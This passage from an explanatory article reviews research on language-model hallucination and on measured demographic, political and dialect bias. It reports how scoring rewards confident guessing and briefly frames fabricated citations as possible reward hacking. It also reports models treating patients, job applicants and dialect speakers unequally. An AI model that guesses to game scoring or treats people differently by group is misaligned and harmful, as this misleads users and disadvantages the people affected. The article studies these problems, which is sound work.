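Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means that *c* must be greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make the threshold equal to a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

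L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. For 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The *Nature* article uses the correct value.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is a high one. They want developers to apply this to the main tests of ability, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

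To see whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives, the researchers tested a simple safeguard on GPT-5 and three other leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But its scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%.

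With open rubrics, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers replaced abstention with a choice of the better answer.

Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models careful enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when an error lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Changing the reward during training may do more to reduce wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that gave models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives affect how often models guess, though the result comes from experimental training, not from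 GPT-4.

### Other causes of false answers

The Is-It-Valid theorem assumes error-free training text, but real training text contains mistakes, conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, which a base model can learn as readily as facts. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the training data contain errors. Post-training reduces some of the errors a model learns this way.

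Training text can lack recent events, such as the overruling of *Roe v. Wade*, but may repeat the outdated information many times, so the model can state it with high confidence. Search can supply newer facts, but when it finds nothing useful, a test with no penalty for errors still rewards guessing.

Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, causes errors unrelated to missing facts. The preprint gives the example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, though the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

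Models can also confuse what a supplied text supports with what they have learned elsewhere. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias. The researchers gave models a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the premise with one that did not support the conclusion, such as "George Bush resided in Texas".

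They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted the unrelated premise as support 41% of the time when it had judged the conclusion true, and 19% of the time otherwise. LLaMA and PaLM also made this mistake about twice as often for conclusions they judged true. These two models had only been pretrained, so the bias does not come from RLHF. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference.

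Names seem to trigger the remembered facts. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names with those of other well-known people, places or things, the share of valid conclusions that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92% to 55%, although the logic had not changed.

The evidence for GPT-4 is more limited because the researchers gave it only the original premises. They used the other three models' answers to estimate which conclusions it would remember as true. GPT-4 scored 85.1 out of 100 where relying on those estimated memories would have led to the right answer, and 67.6 where it would have led to the wrong one. Guessing could have scored 70.3 and 62.0 on these two sets, so GPT-4's advantage over guessing fell from about 15 points to 6.

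This bias can cause closed-domain hallucinations. For example, when an employee asks about leave, the model may answer from rules it encountered in training even if it has been given the company's rulebook. The answer can be true of most companies but wrong for this one.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely. The paper represents the truth as a function that gives a correct output for every input, and defines hallucination as any difference between that output and the model's. A language model is a computer program, and results from learning theory show that no such program can learn every computable function. A model that people use to solve every kind of problem must therefore fail on some.

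The theorem does not establish how often a model will fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model fails on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. Those inputs can still be very rare in practice. For example, a model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many inputs, but few users would notice.

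OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers only questions that are on a fixed list or that a calculator can solve, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which pretraining pushes towards calibration.

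Both results can be true because they use different definitions. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure if the correct output is something else, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that abstaining on every input trivially avoids hallucination. It is more useful to ask how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating.

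In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers instructed GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked the evidence to answer. It gave no hallucinated answers in a 50-question test, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. A test this small cannot show that the hallucination rate would stay at zero in ordinary use.

### Objections to the incentive account

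Kalai and colleagues say a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or because its training rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that their analysis does not separate these causes empirically. The comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows that instructions can change how often a model guesses, but it does not show how much of the tendency to guess came from accuracy-based tests, because the models also differed in other ways.

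The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a largely favourable review, raises the problem of unfamiliar questions. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident, and the surgeon who cannot operate on his son is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is simply the father, but models may still give a surprising answer. A penalty for wrong answers would not help if the model were highly confident in its wrong answer.

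This objection limits the proposal but does not refute it. The two-answer safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA, so many wrong answers come with a detectable sign of uncertainty. The safeguard would miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

The review also expresses doubt that companies will adopt scoring that makes their products look worse. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use.

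Companies can still make different choices under market pressure. In late 2026, leading models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59%, even though their developers compete on many of the same accuracy tests.

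## Measured biases: medicine, hiring, politics and language

Researchers measure bias by comparing a model's answers with each other or with statistics about real people. In tests of the GPT-4 models, women and Black people fared worse in some tasks and better in others, by varying amounts, and several careful studies found no difference.

### How a paired-prompt test works

The paired-prompt test comes from research on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

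To run such a test on a language model, a researcher first picks a case in which group membership should make no difference, such as an application for an office job, and then chooses a cue that signals the group. A prompt can state a person's race or sex outright, but the model may then respond more cautiously. In *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave someone's race. Many researchers therefore use names instead, preferably several for each group, since a single name can have associations of its own.

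The researcher then makes copies of the prompt that differ only in the cue, sends them to the model and compares the answers. Gao and colleagues did this with 24,024 pairs of job candidates, asking each model for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer add nothing to the gap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the candidate with the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore

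(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether such a lopsided split could be chance. With *b* and *c* as the two counts,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation for a value of 186.

A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate of such changes the noise floor. They cite measurements on six models in a clinical task, where between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated answers differed. If 10% of a model's answers change when researchers swap a patient's sex, the swap may therefore have had no effect. Few studies report the noise floor, so many published "flip rates" are hard to interpret.

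Measured bias also depends on which cue a prompt uses to signal a person's group. Young and Matthews describe a test of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A test that uses names may therefore miss a bias that a stated label would reveal, or the reverse.

### Comparing generated cases with population figures

Another method has the model invent the patient or applicant. For example, a researcher asks it many times to describe a person with a given disease, counts how many of these people are women or Black, and compares those shares with the shares among real patients. This measures whom the model presents as typical. Unlike a paired test, it requires good population statistics.

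The two methods can produce different results for the same model. A model that nearly always makes the heart patients it invents male might still diagnose a woman correctly when a doctor supplies her notes. The invented cases would do harm mainly in teaching, where students could learn to expect heart failure in men.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They first had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses, dividing the requests among ten wordings so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing.

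When GPT-4 wrote patient cases, it exaggerated real differences in disease rates between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 made the patient a Black woman in 810 of 1,000 cases. For rheumatoid arthritis, which is also more common in women, 97% of the patients whose gender it gave were female. For conditions that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. Hispanic and Asian patients appeared too rarely, except in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where they appeared too often.

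Mentioning a country made some of the distortions worse. When a prompt placed the teacher in Canada, GPT-4 produced more White patients for most diagnoses than it did without a location, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues repeated the exercise for 15 heart and circulatory conditions in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025). GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 heart-failure patients male, although men account for about half of real cases. It made 878 of 1,000 patients with high blood pressure male, although the real share is 49%. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points.

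GPT-4o did somewhat better. It overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four, by 17 points. Some of its results were as skewed as GPT-4's. It made 927 of 1,000 heart-attack patients male, although about 61% of real patients are men. Krieger and colleagues chose major diseases and ones with known or perceived sex differences to improve their chances of finding bias, so the averages may not hold for medicine as a whole.

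### Diagnosis and treatment of the same patient

For the paired part of their study, Zack and colleagues took 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for doctors. They chose cases where the patient's race and gender should not alter the list of likely diagnoses. They changed only those details and gave GPT-4 each version 25 times.

In seven of the 19 cases, the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 put mononucleosis first every time for White patients, but in only 42 of 50 answers for Black men and 32 of 50 each for Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining answers, it put gonorrhoea of the throat first. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men.

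Across the 19 cases, GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of answers about a man and 58% of answers about an otherwise identical woman.

Other results contradicted the usual stereotypes. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far it agreed, from 1 to 5, that a patient was exaggerating their pain. The average was highest for White men, at 3.84, compared with 2.24 for Black women. But in another case, GPT-4 agreed more strongly that a patient was abusing the opioid Percocet when the patient was a Black man than a woman of any race. Because no group was rated least favorably in every case, an average over all cases could hide large differences in particular ones.

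Krieger and colleagues tested GPT-4o's diagnoses using 50 real hospital notes. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked the model 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. Accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 cases. It was lower for the female version in eight of them and for the male version in three.

These differences varied widely in size. An abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, had an average rank of 6.23 for men and 9.11 for women, a gap that could delay the right scan for women. For coronary artery disease, the averages were nearly identical, at 3.03 and 3.06. For one type of heart attack, they were 10.47 and 10.91. Since the list had only ten diagnoses, these last two averages suggest that GPT-4o usually left the right answer out for both sexes. Krieger and colleagues describe their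 results as a source of hypotheses because the notes came from a single hospital and the study did not measure delays in care.

### A study that found no racial difference

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*. In March 2023, they tested GPT-4 on 45 typical cases, first without mentioning race and then with a sentence stating that the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. GPT-4 diagnosed 44 correctly without the sentence and all 45 with it, whichever group the sentence named. Three doctors got 41 of the same cases right by consensus.

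The cases were too easy to reveal a difference in diagnosis. Every group scored 100%, so the test could not detect a bias that moved the right answer from first to second place in a few harder cases. Zack and colleagues could detect much smaller changes because they chose NEJM Healer for its difficult diagnoses, repeated each version many times and recorded the position of the right answer on a longer list.

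Ito and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how urgently each patient needed care. It chose the right level in 30 of 45 cases for White and Asian patients and in 28 for Black and Hispanic patients. This gap is well within random variation, since GPT-4 changed its answer about urgency in nine of the 45 cases when the researchers reran the original cases. With so few cases, the study could have detected only a large racial difference.

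The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 could give patients of every race the right diagnosis in a textbook case and still recommend fewer scans for Black patients in a harder one. Ito and colleagues did not test GPT-4's recommendations for scans or its judgments of patients' honesty.

### The wider medical evidence

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. They warn that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no bias. The count also looks high, because the review's summaries describe four of the studies as finding little or no bias.

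Only eight of the 24 studies covered GPT-4, and their results are more evenly split. According to the same summaries, four found bias, three found little or none, and one found no significant racial bias in diagnosis but found that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people. The other 16 examined older or different models, some far simpler than GPT-4.

One of the eight, *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It changed the race in 200 patient profiles and had the models write full medical reports, including the expected cost and length of stay. GPT-3.5 tended to predict higher costs and longer stays for White patients. GPT-4's cost estimates were more balanced, but its predictions of hospital stays followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 also gave no definite cost in 29% of reports,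 compared with 16% for GPT-3.5, so some of the apparent improvement may come from vaguer answers.

### Newer models and pain treatment

Pain is a good subject for tests of bias because doctors have to judge it from what a patient reports and does. Young and Matthews cite evidence that human doctors do not judge it equally. In a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. An earlier test by a different group found that patients' race and sex did not affect the pain ratings or opioid recommendations that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave in 40 real cases.

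Young and Matthews extended the question to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, in 24 configurations. They tested eight combinations of race and sex, stating them outright in some prompts and implying them through the patient's name in others. To reduce noise, they compared each patient with a White man in the same case and used the same random seed for both, which fixes the model's random choices.

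None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger part of the study remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 69 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The researchers could also rule out differences in pain ratings of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Their evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller experiment with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

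The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's. Technical settings also differed between configurations, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

Other recent studies of medical tasks still find differences. Young and Matthews mention one in which the accuracy of 12 models on exam questions varied by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. In a test of emergency care, models gave patients a harmfully wrong priority because of homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, which tests limited to race and sex would have missed. The models did not make such errors because of race.

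### Job applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-4 and seven other models on the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. The models rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

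The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, although this varied more between models. To test whether the diversity of the district's pupils explained the result, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern remained, but they ran this check only on GPT-3.5.

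Averaging scores by race can hide opposite effects for men and women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers had an OpenAI GPT model score randomised résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. On average, the model scored Black candidates only 0.07 points lower than White candidates. Compared with White men, however, it scored Black men 0.30 points lower and Black women 0.38 points higher.

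The models Gao and colleagues tested included the smaller GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4 itself. The researchers used real job advertisements and told each model to act as a hiring manager. The table gives the percentage of candidates with White names who received a "yes", minus the percentage for Black names.

| Model | Release | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
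| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

For comparison, a large field experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White names. GPT-4o mini's gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, at about six extra callbacks per thousand applications. That difference is slight for any one applicant but could add up at a company that screens millions. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, most later models favoured women, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap.

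Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, from favouring White candidates in 2023 to favouring Black candidates or neither from 2024 onwards. But their earlier generation consists of a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates for teaching jobs. The two studies used different applications and instructions, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5. The direction of a hiring bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so an employer cannot infer it from a test on a different job.

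Young and Matthews cite a replication across hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings changed the results about as much as the applicants' identities did.

### Advice about a named person

Salinas and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for Black people and women in GPT-4's advice. Their prompts asked for a number, such as the first offer to make for a bicycle, the salary to offer a new employee or a candidate's chance of winning an election. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

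GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a name common among Black people, and lower offers to women than to men. This bias benefits the user at the expense of the seller, who may never know that a model was involved. Across the study, names associated with Black women received the worst results. The exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favoured Black athletes, which also fits a stereotype.

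Extra description, such as the make and year of a car, reduced some gaps but created a racial one when the item was a house. In some answers, GPT-4 explained that it assumed the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, the car's estimated market value, worked far better and made the offers almost identical for every group.

This may partly explain why the advice was less favourable to minorities than the hiring scores. When a prompt contains little more than a name, GPT-4 has to fill in the rest, while a full application includes the qualifications it needs. But more detail did not always reduce the bias. GPT-4o gave broadly similar results, and the other models in the study were more biased than GPT-4.

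In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) mention another test in which GPT-4 showed biased associations that had little effect on tasks such as judging cover letters. More recent work on names has mostly covered other models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models that run on a user's own computer to choose between names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models chose White names and less typically male names more often, but the results depended heavily on the sentence.

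### How the user's own name changes answers

Most people use ChatGPT for help with their own affairs, not to rank job applicants. OpenAI therefore studied whether the chatbot treats users differently based on their names, which it can get from earlier chats or a user's profile. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real chats and had six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, answer them for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, without knowing who had received which.

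One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time for everyone. By luck, a quarter of the pairs would then give education to the woman and engineering to the man, though her name had made no difference. Another quarter would do the opposite. OpenAI therefore used a net rate:

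H = (rate of stereotyped pairs) − (rate of reversed pairs)

In this example, H is 25% − 25% = 0. In the actual test, names shifted the answers to this prompt, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" projects to "some".

On random English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher on open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

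These rates are low, but they depend on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judging OpenAI's own models. To check its judgements, the researchers asked people to rate some of the same pairs. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs closely for gender, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons between Black and White names and only 0.34 between Hispanic and White names. This makes OpenAI's finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes less certain.

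Stereotypes were also about twice as common when ChatGPT got the user's name from its memory of earlier chats as when it got the name from the user's profile. The study covers only the first reply in English chats, so it could miss differences that build up over a conversation. It also couldn't capture differences in how groups write, because it used the same message with every name.

### Political bias

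People disagree about what counts as an unbiased answer to a political question. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, point out that an answer can seem neutral in one country and slanted in another. A measurement of political bias therefore depends on the standard the researcher chooses.

A common way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a questionnaire designed for voters. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models, including GPT-4. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of the tests. Base models scored closer to the centre, but they often failed to answer coherently, so the comparison does not establish where the leaning comes from.

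In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues criticise the use of questionnaires to measure a model's politics. Questionnaires make a model choose from fixed options such as "agree" and "strongly disagree", and researchers often add instructions to stop it from declining. Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers changed when they weren't forced to choose, when the instruction or question was reworded, and when they could reply at length. Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so its score may be a poor guide to the answers they receive.

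This objection weakens claims about a model's exact position, but it does not show that the models are neutral, since open-ended answers can also favour one side through the facts they include or the arguments they leave out.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare models with each other, so they don't need a neutral standard. They give several models the same questions, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far one model's answers lie from the rest. A second method has a language model score each answer for bias. Both methods identify outliers, so neither would detect a bias that all the models shared equally.

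OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

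OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier models such as GPT-4o. The models were close to neutral on calmly worded prompts and less neutral on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording pulled them further from neutrality than strongly conservative wording. The company estimated from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

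That estimate is consistent with the questionnaires. Most chats have nothing to do with politics, so even a marked political leaning would seldom show up in them. OpenAI also defined the five faults and built the grader itself, and another organisation might count different responses as biased.

Salinas and colleagues cite an earlier résumé study of GPT-3.5 and three other models that found some bias by political affiliation but none by race or gender.

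### Weaker performance outside English

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it compared the model's accuracy across languages by using a translation program to put the multiple-choice test MMLU into 26 languages besides English. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English, 84.0% in Spanish, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers. It was wrong more than two and a half times as often in Telugu as in English, though translation errors may account for part of the gap.

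GPT-4 still scored higher in 24 of the 26 languages than GPT-3.5 did in English. The exceptions were Telugu and Marathi.

The gap has narrowed in later models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported scores of about 90% on professionally translated questions in most of the languages it tested, but only about 80% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Multiple-choice scores leave out much of what users need, such as natural phrasing and knowledge of local laws and customs.

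GPT models can do very well on some practical tasks in widely spoken languages. Omar and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated common questions about kidney transplants from English into Spanish. The models' translations were more accurate and more culturally sensitive than those by human translators.

People can also receive worse answers in English if it is not their first language. Eloundou and colleagues cite an experiment that added a short description of the user to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered the same questions less accurately when the description indicated weaker English or less education. A test that varied only the user's name could easily miss this difference in quality of service.

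## How bias enters the model

A language model learns stereotypes in pretraining, the same way it learns grammar and facts. Post-training can weaken, hide or strengthen these stereotypes, and the way a program picks words from the model's probabilities can exaggerate them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so much of the evidence about the causes of its bias comes from other models.

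### Unbalanced training text

Text from the web over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives, according to the review *AI biases as asymmetries*. OpenAI acknowledged that most of GPT-4's pretraining data was in English. Some varieties of English are rare, however. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, may account for only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

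Developers can widen such gaps when they clean the data. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in African American English. OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to remove erotic text before training GPT-4, but did not report whether this removed more text about some groups than others.

The model also learns which words tend to appear together. Some of these patterns reflect real differences, such as the higher rate of sarcoidosis among Black women, and others are stereotypes. Pretraining treats both alike, because it scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token.

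In medicine, bias and factual error can be hard to separate. When Krieger and colleagues changed only the patient's sex in real hospital notes, GPT-4o sometimes ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the average rank was 6.48 in the female version and 8.06 in the male version. The researchers suggest that training text often mentions women's heart symptoms alongside words such as "anxiety" and "stress", which they call a potential source of the bias.

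Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, could look for such a link because they used OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public training data. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one description, such as whether Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. They then measured how strongly the training text connected each description with the group, using pointwise mutual information:

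PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that words x and y appear together, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. The result is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often.

The models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the training text favoured that pairing. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from the 2,000th training step. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

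### How generation exaggerates a skew

Suppose 60% of the patients with a certain disease in the training text are men, and the model has learned this share exactly. When a user asks for a typical case, the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.4. If the program always picks the most likely word, every case will be male, even though the model's probabilities were accurate.

OpenAI noted that at this setting GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to "What is the best bagel place in New York?", and warned that such uniformity could entrench established firms. In hiring, a program that always picks the more likely of two candidates would choose the same one every time, even if its preference were only 51%.

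Programs can instead sample, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. In the example, the share of male patients becomes

0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the share stays at 60%. It rises to 64% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

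Sampling cannot correct probabilities that are already skewed. Krieger and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, and it made 901 of 1,000 heart-failure patients male. If a single token settled each patient's sex, GPT-4 must have given "male" a probability of about 82% before the temperature adjustment. That is still far above the real share of heart-failure patients who are male, so sampling explains little of the skew.

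A model may also acquire new biases during use. Wu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) that this can happen when a model makes repeated decisions and learns from the results. For example, a system whose first few hires from one group did well might keep hiring from that group and never find out how others would have done.

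### Names, postcodes and dialect

Deleting a person's race from a prompt can leave indirect markers of it, since name, postcode and writing style can all correlate with race.

Omar and colleagues describe a study that used a language model to extract the outcomes of patients with seizures. Patients from lower-income postcodes had worse outcomes. This may reflect real differences in health or care, but a model trained on such records could predict a worse outcome from the postcode alone.

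A few words of dialect can be enough for a model to make associations about a speaker's background. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch. All seven linked its words with names common among people with a migration background, and larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so most strongly. This link can let a model treat people differently even when nobody has mentioned their background, although the link is not in itself a negative judgement.

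### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect alone can change a model's judgement of a person, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up".

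The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be an adjective such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The results were broadly similar when they used tweets that did not match in meaning.

The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were all negative. When researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant".

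The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They associated speakers of African American English more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of Standard American English more with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These rates are averages across models and a poor guide to real trials, which have other evidence. But the paired tweets had the same meaning, which suggests that the dialect caused the gaps.

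Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard or badly spelled text did not adequately explain the results. They tested this explanation with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately corrupted text.

GPT-3 was trained without human feedback and GPT-3.5 with it, so comparing them helps show the effect of feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with them rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only the dialect indicated the group, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more prejudice against the dialect.

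Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

Dialect bias persists in some later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had a small GPT-4 model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The ratings favoured Standard American English, and the gap grew when the models rated both tweets together, though not consistently across versions of Llama.

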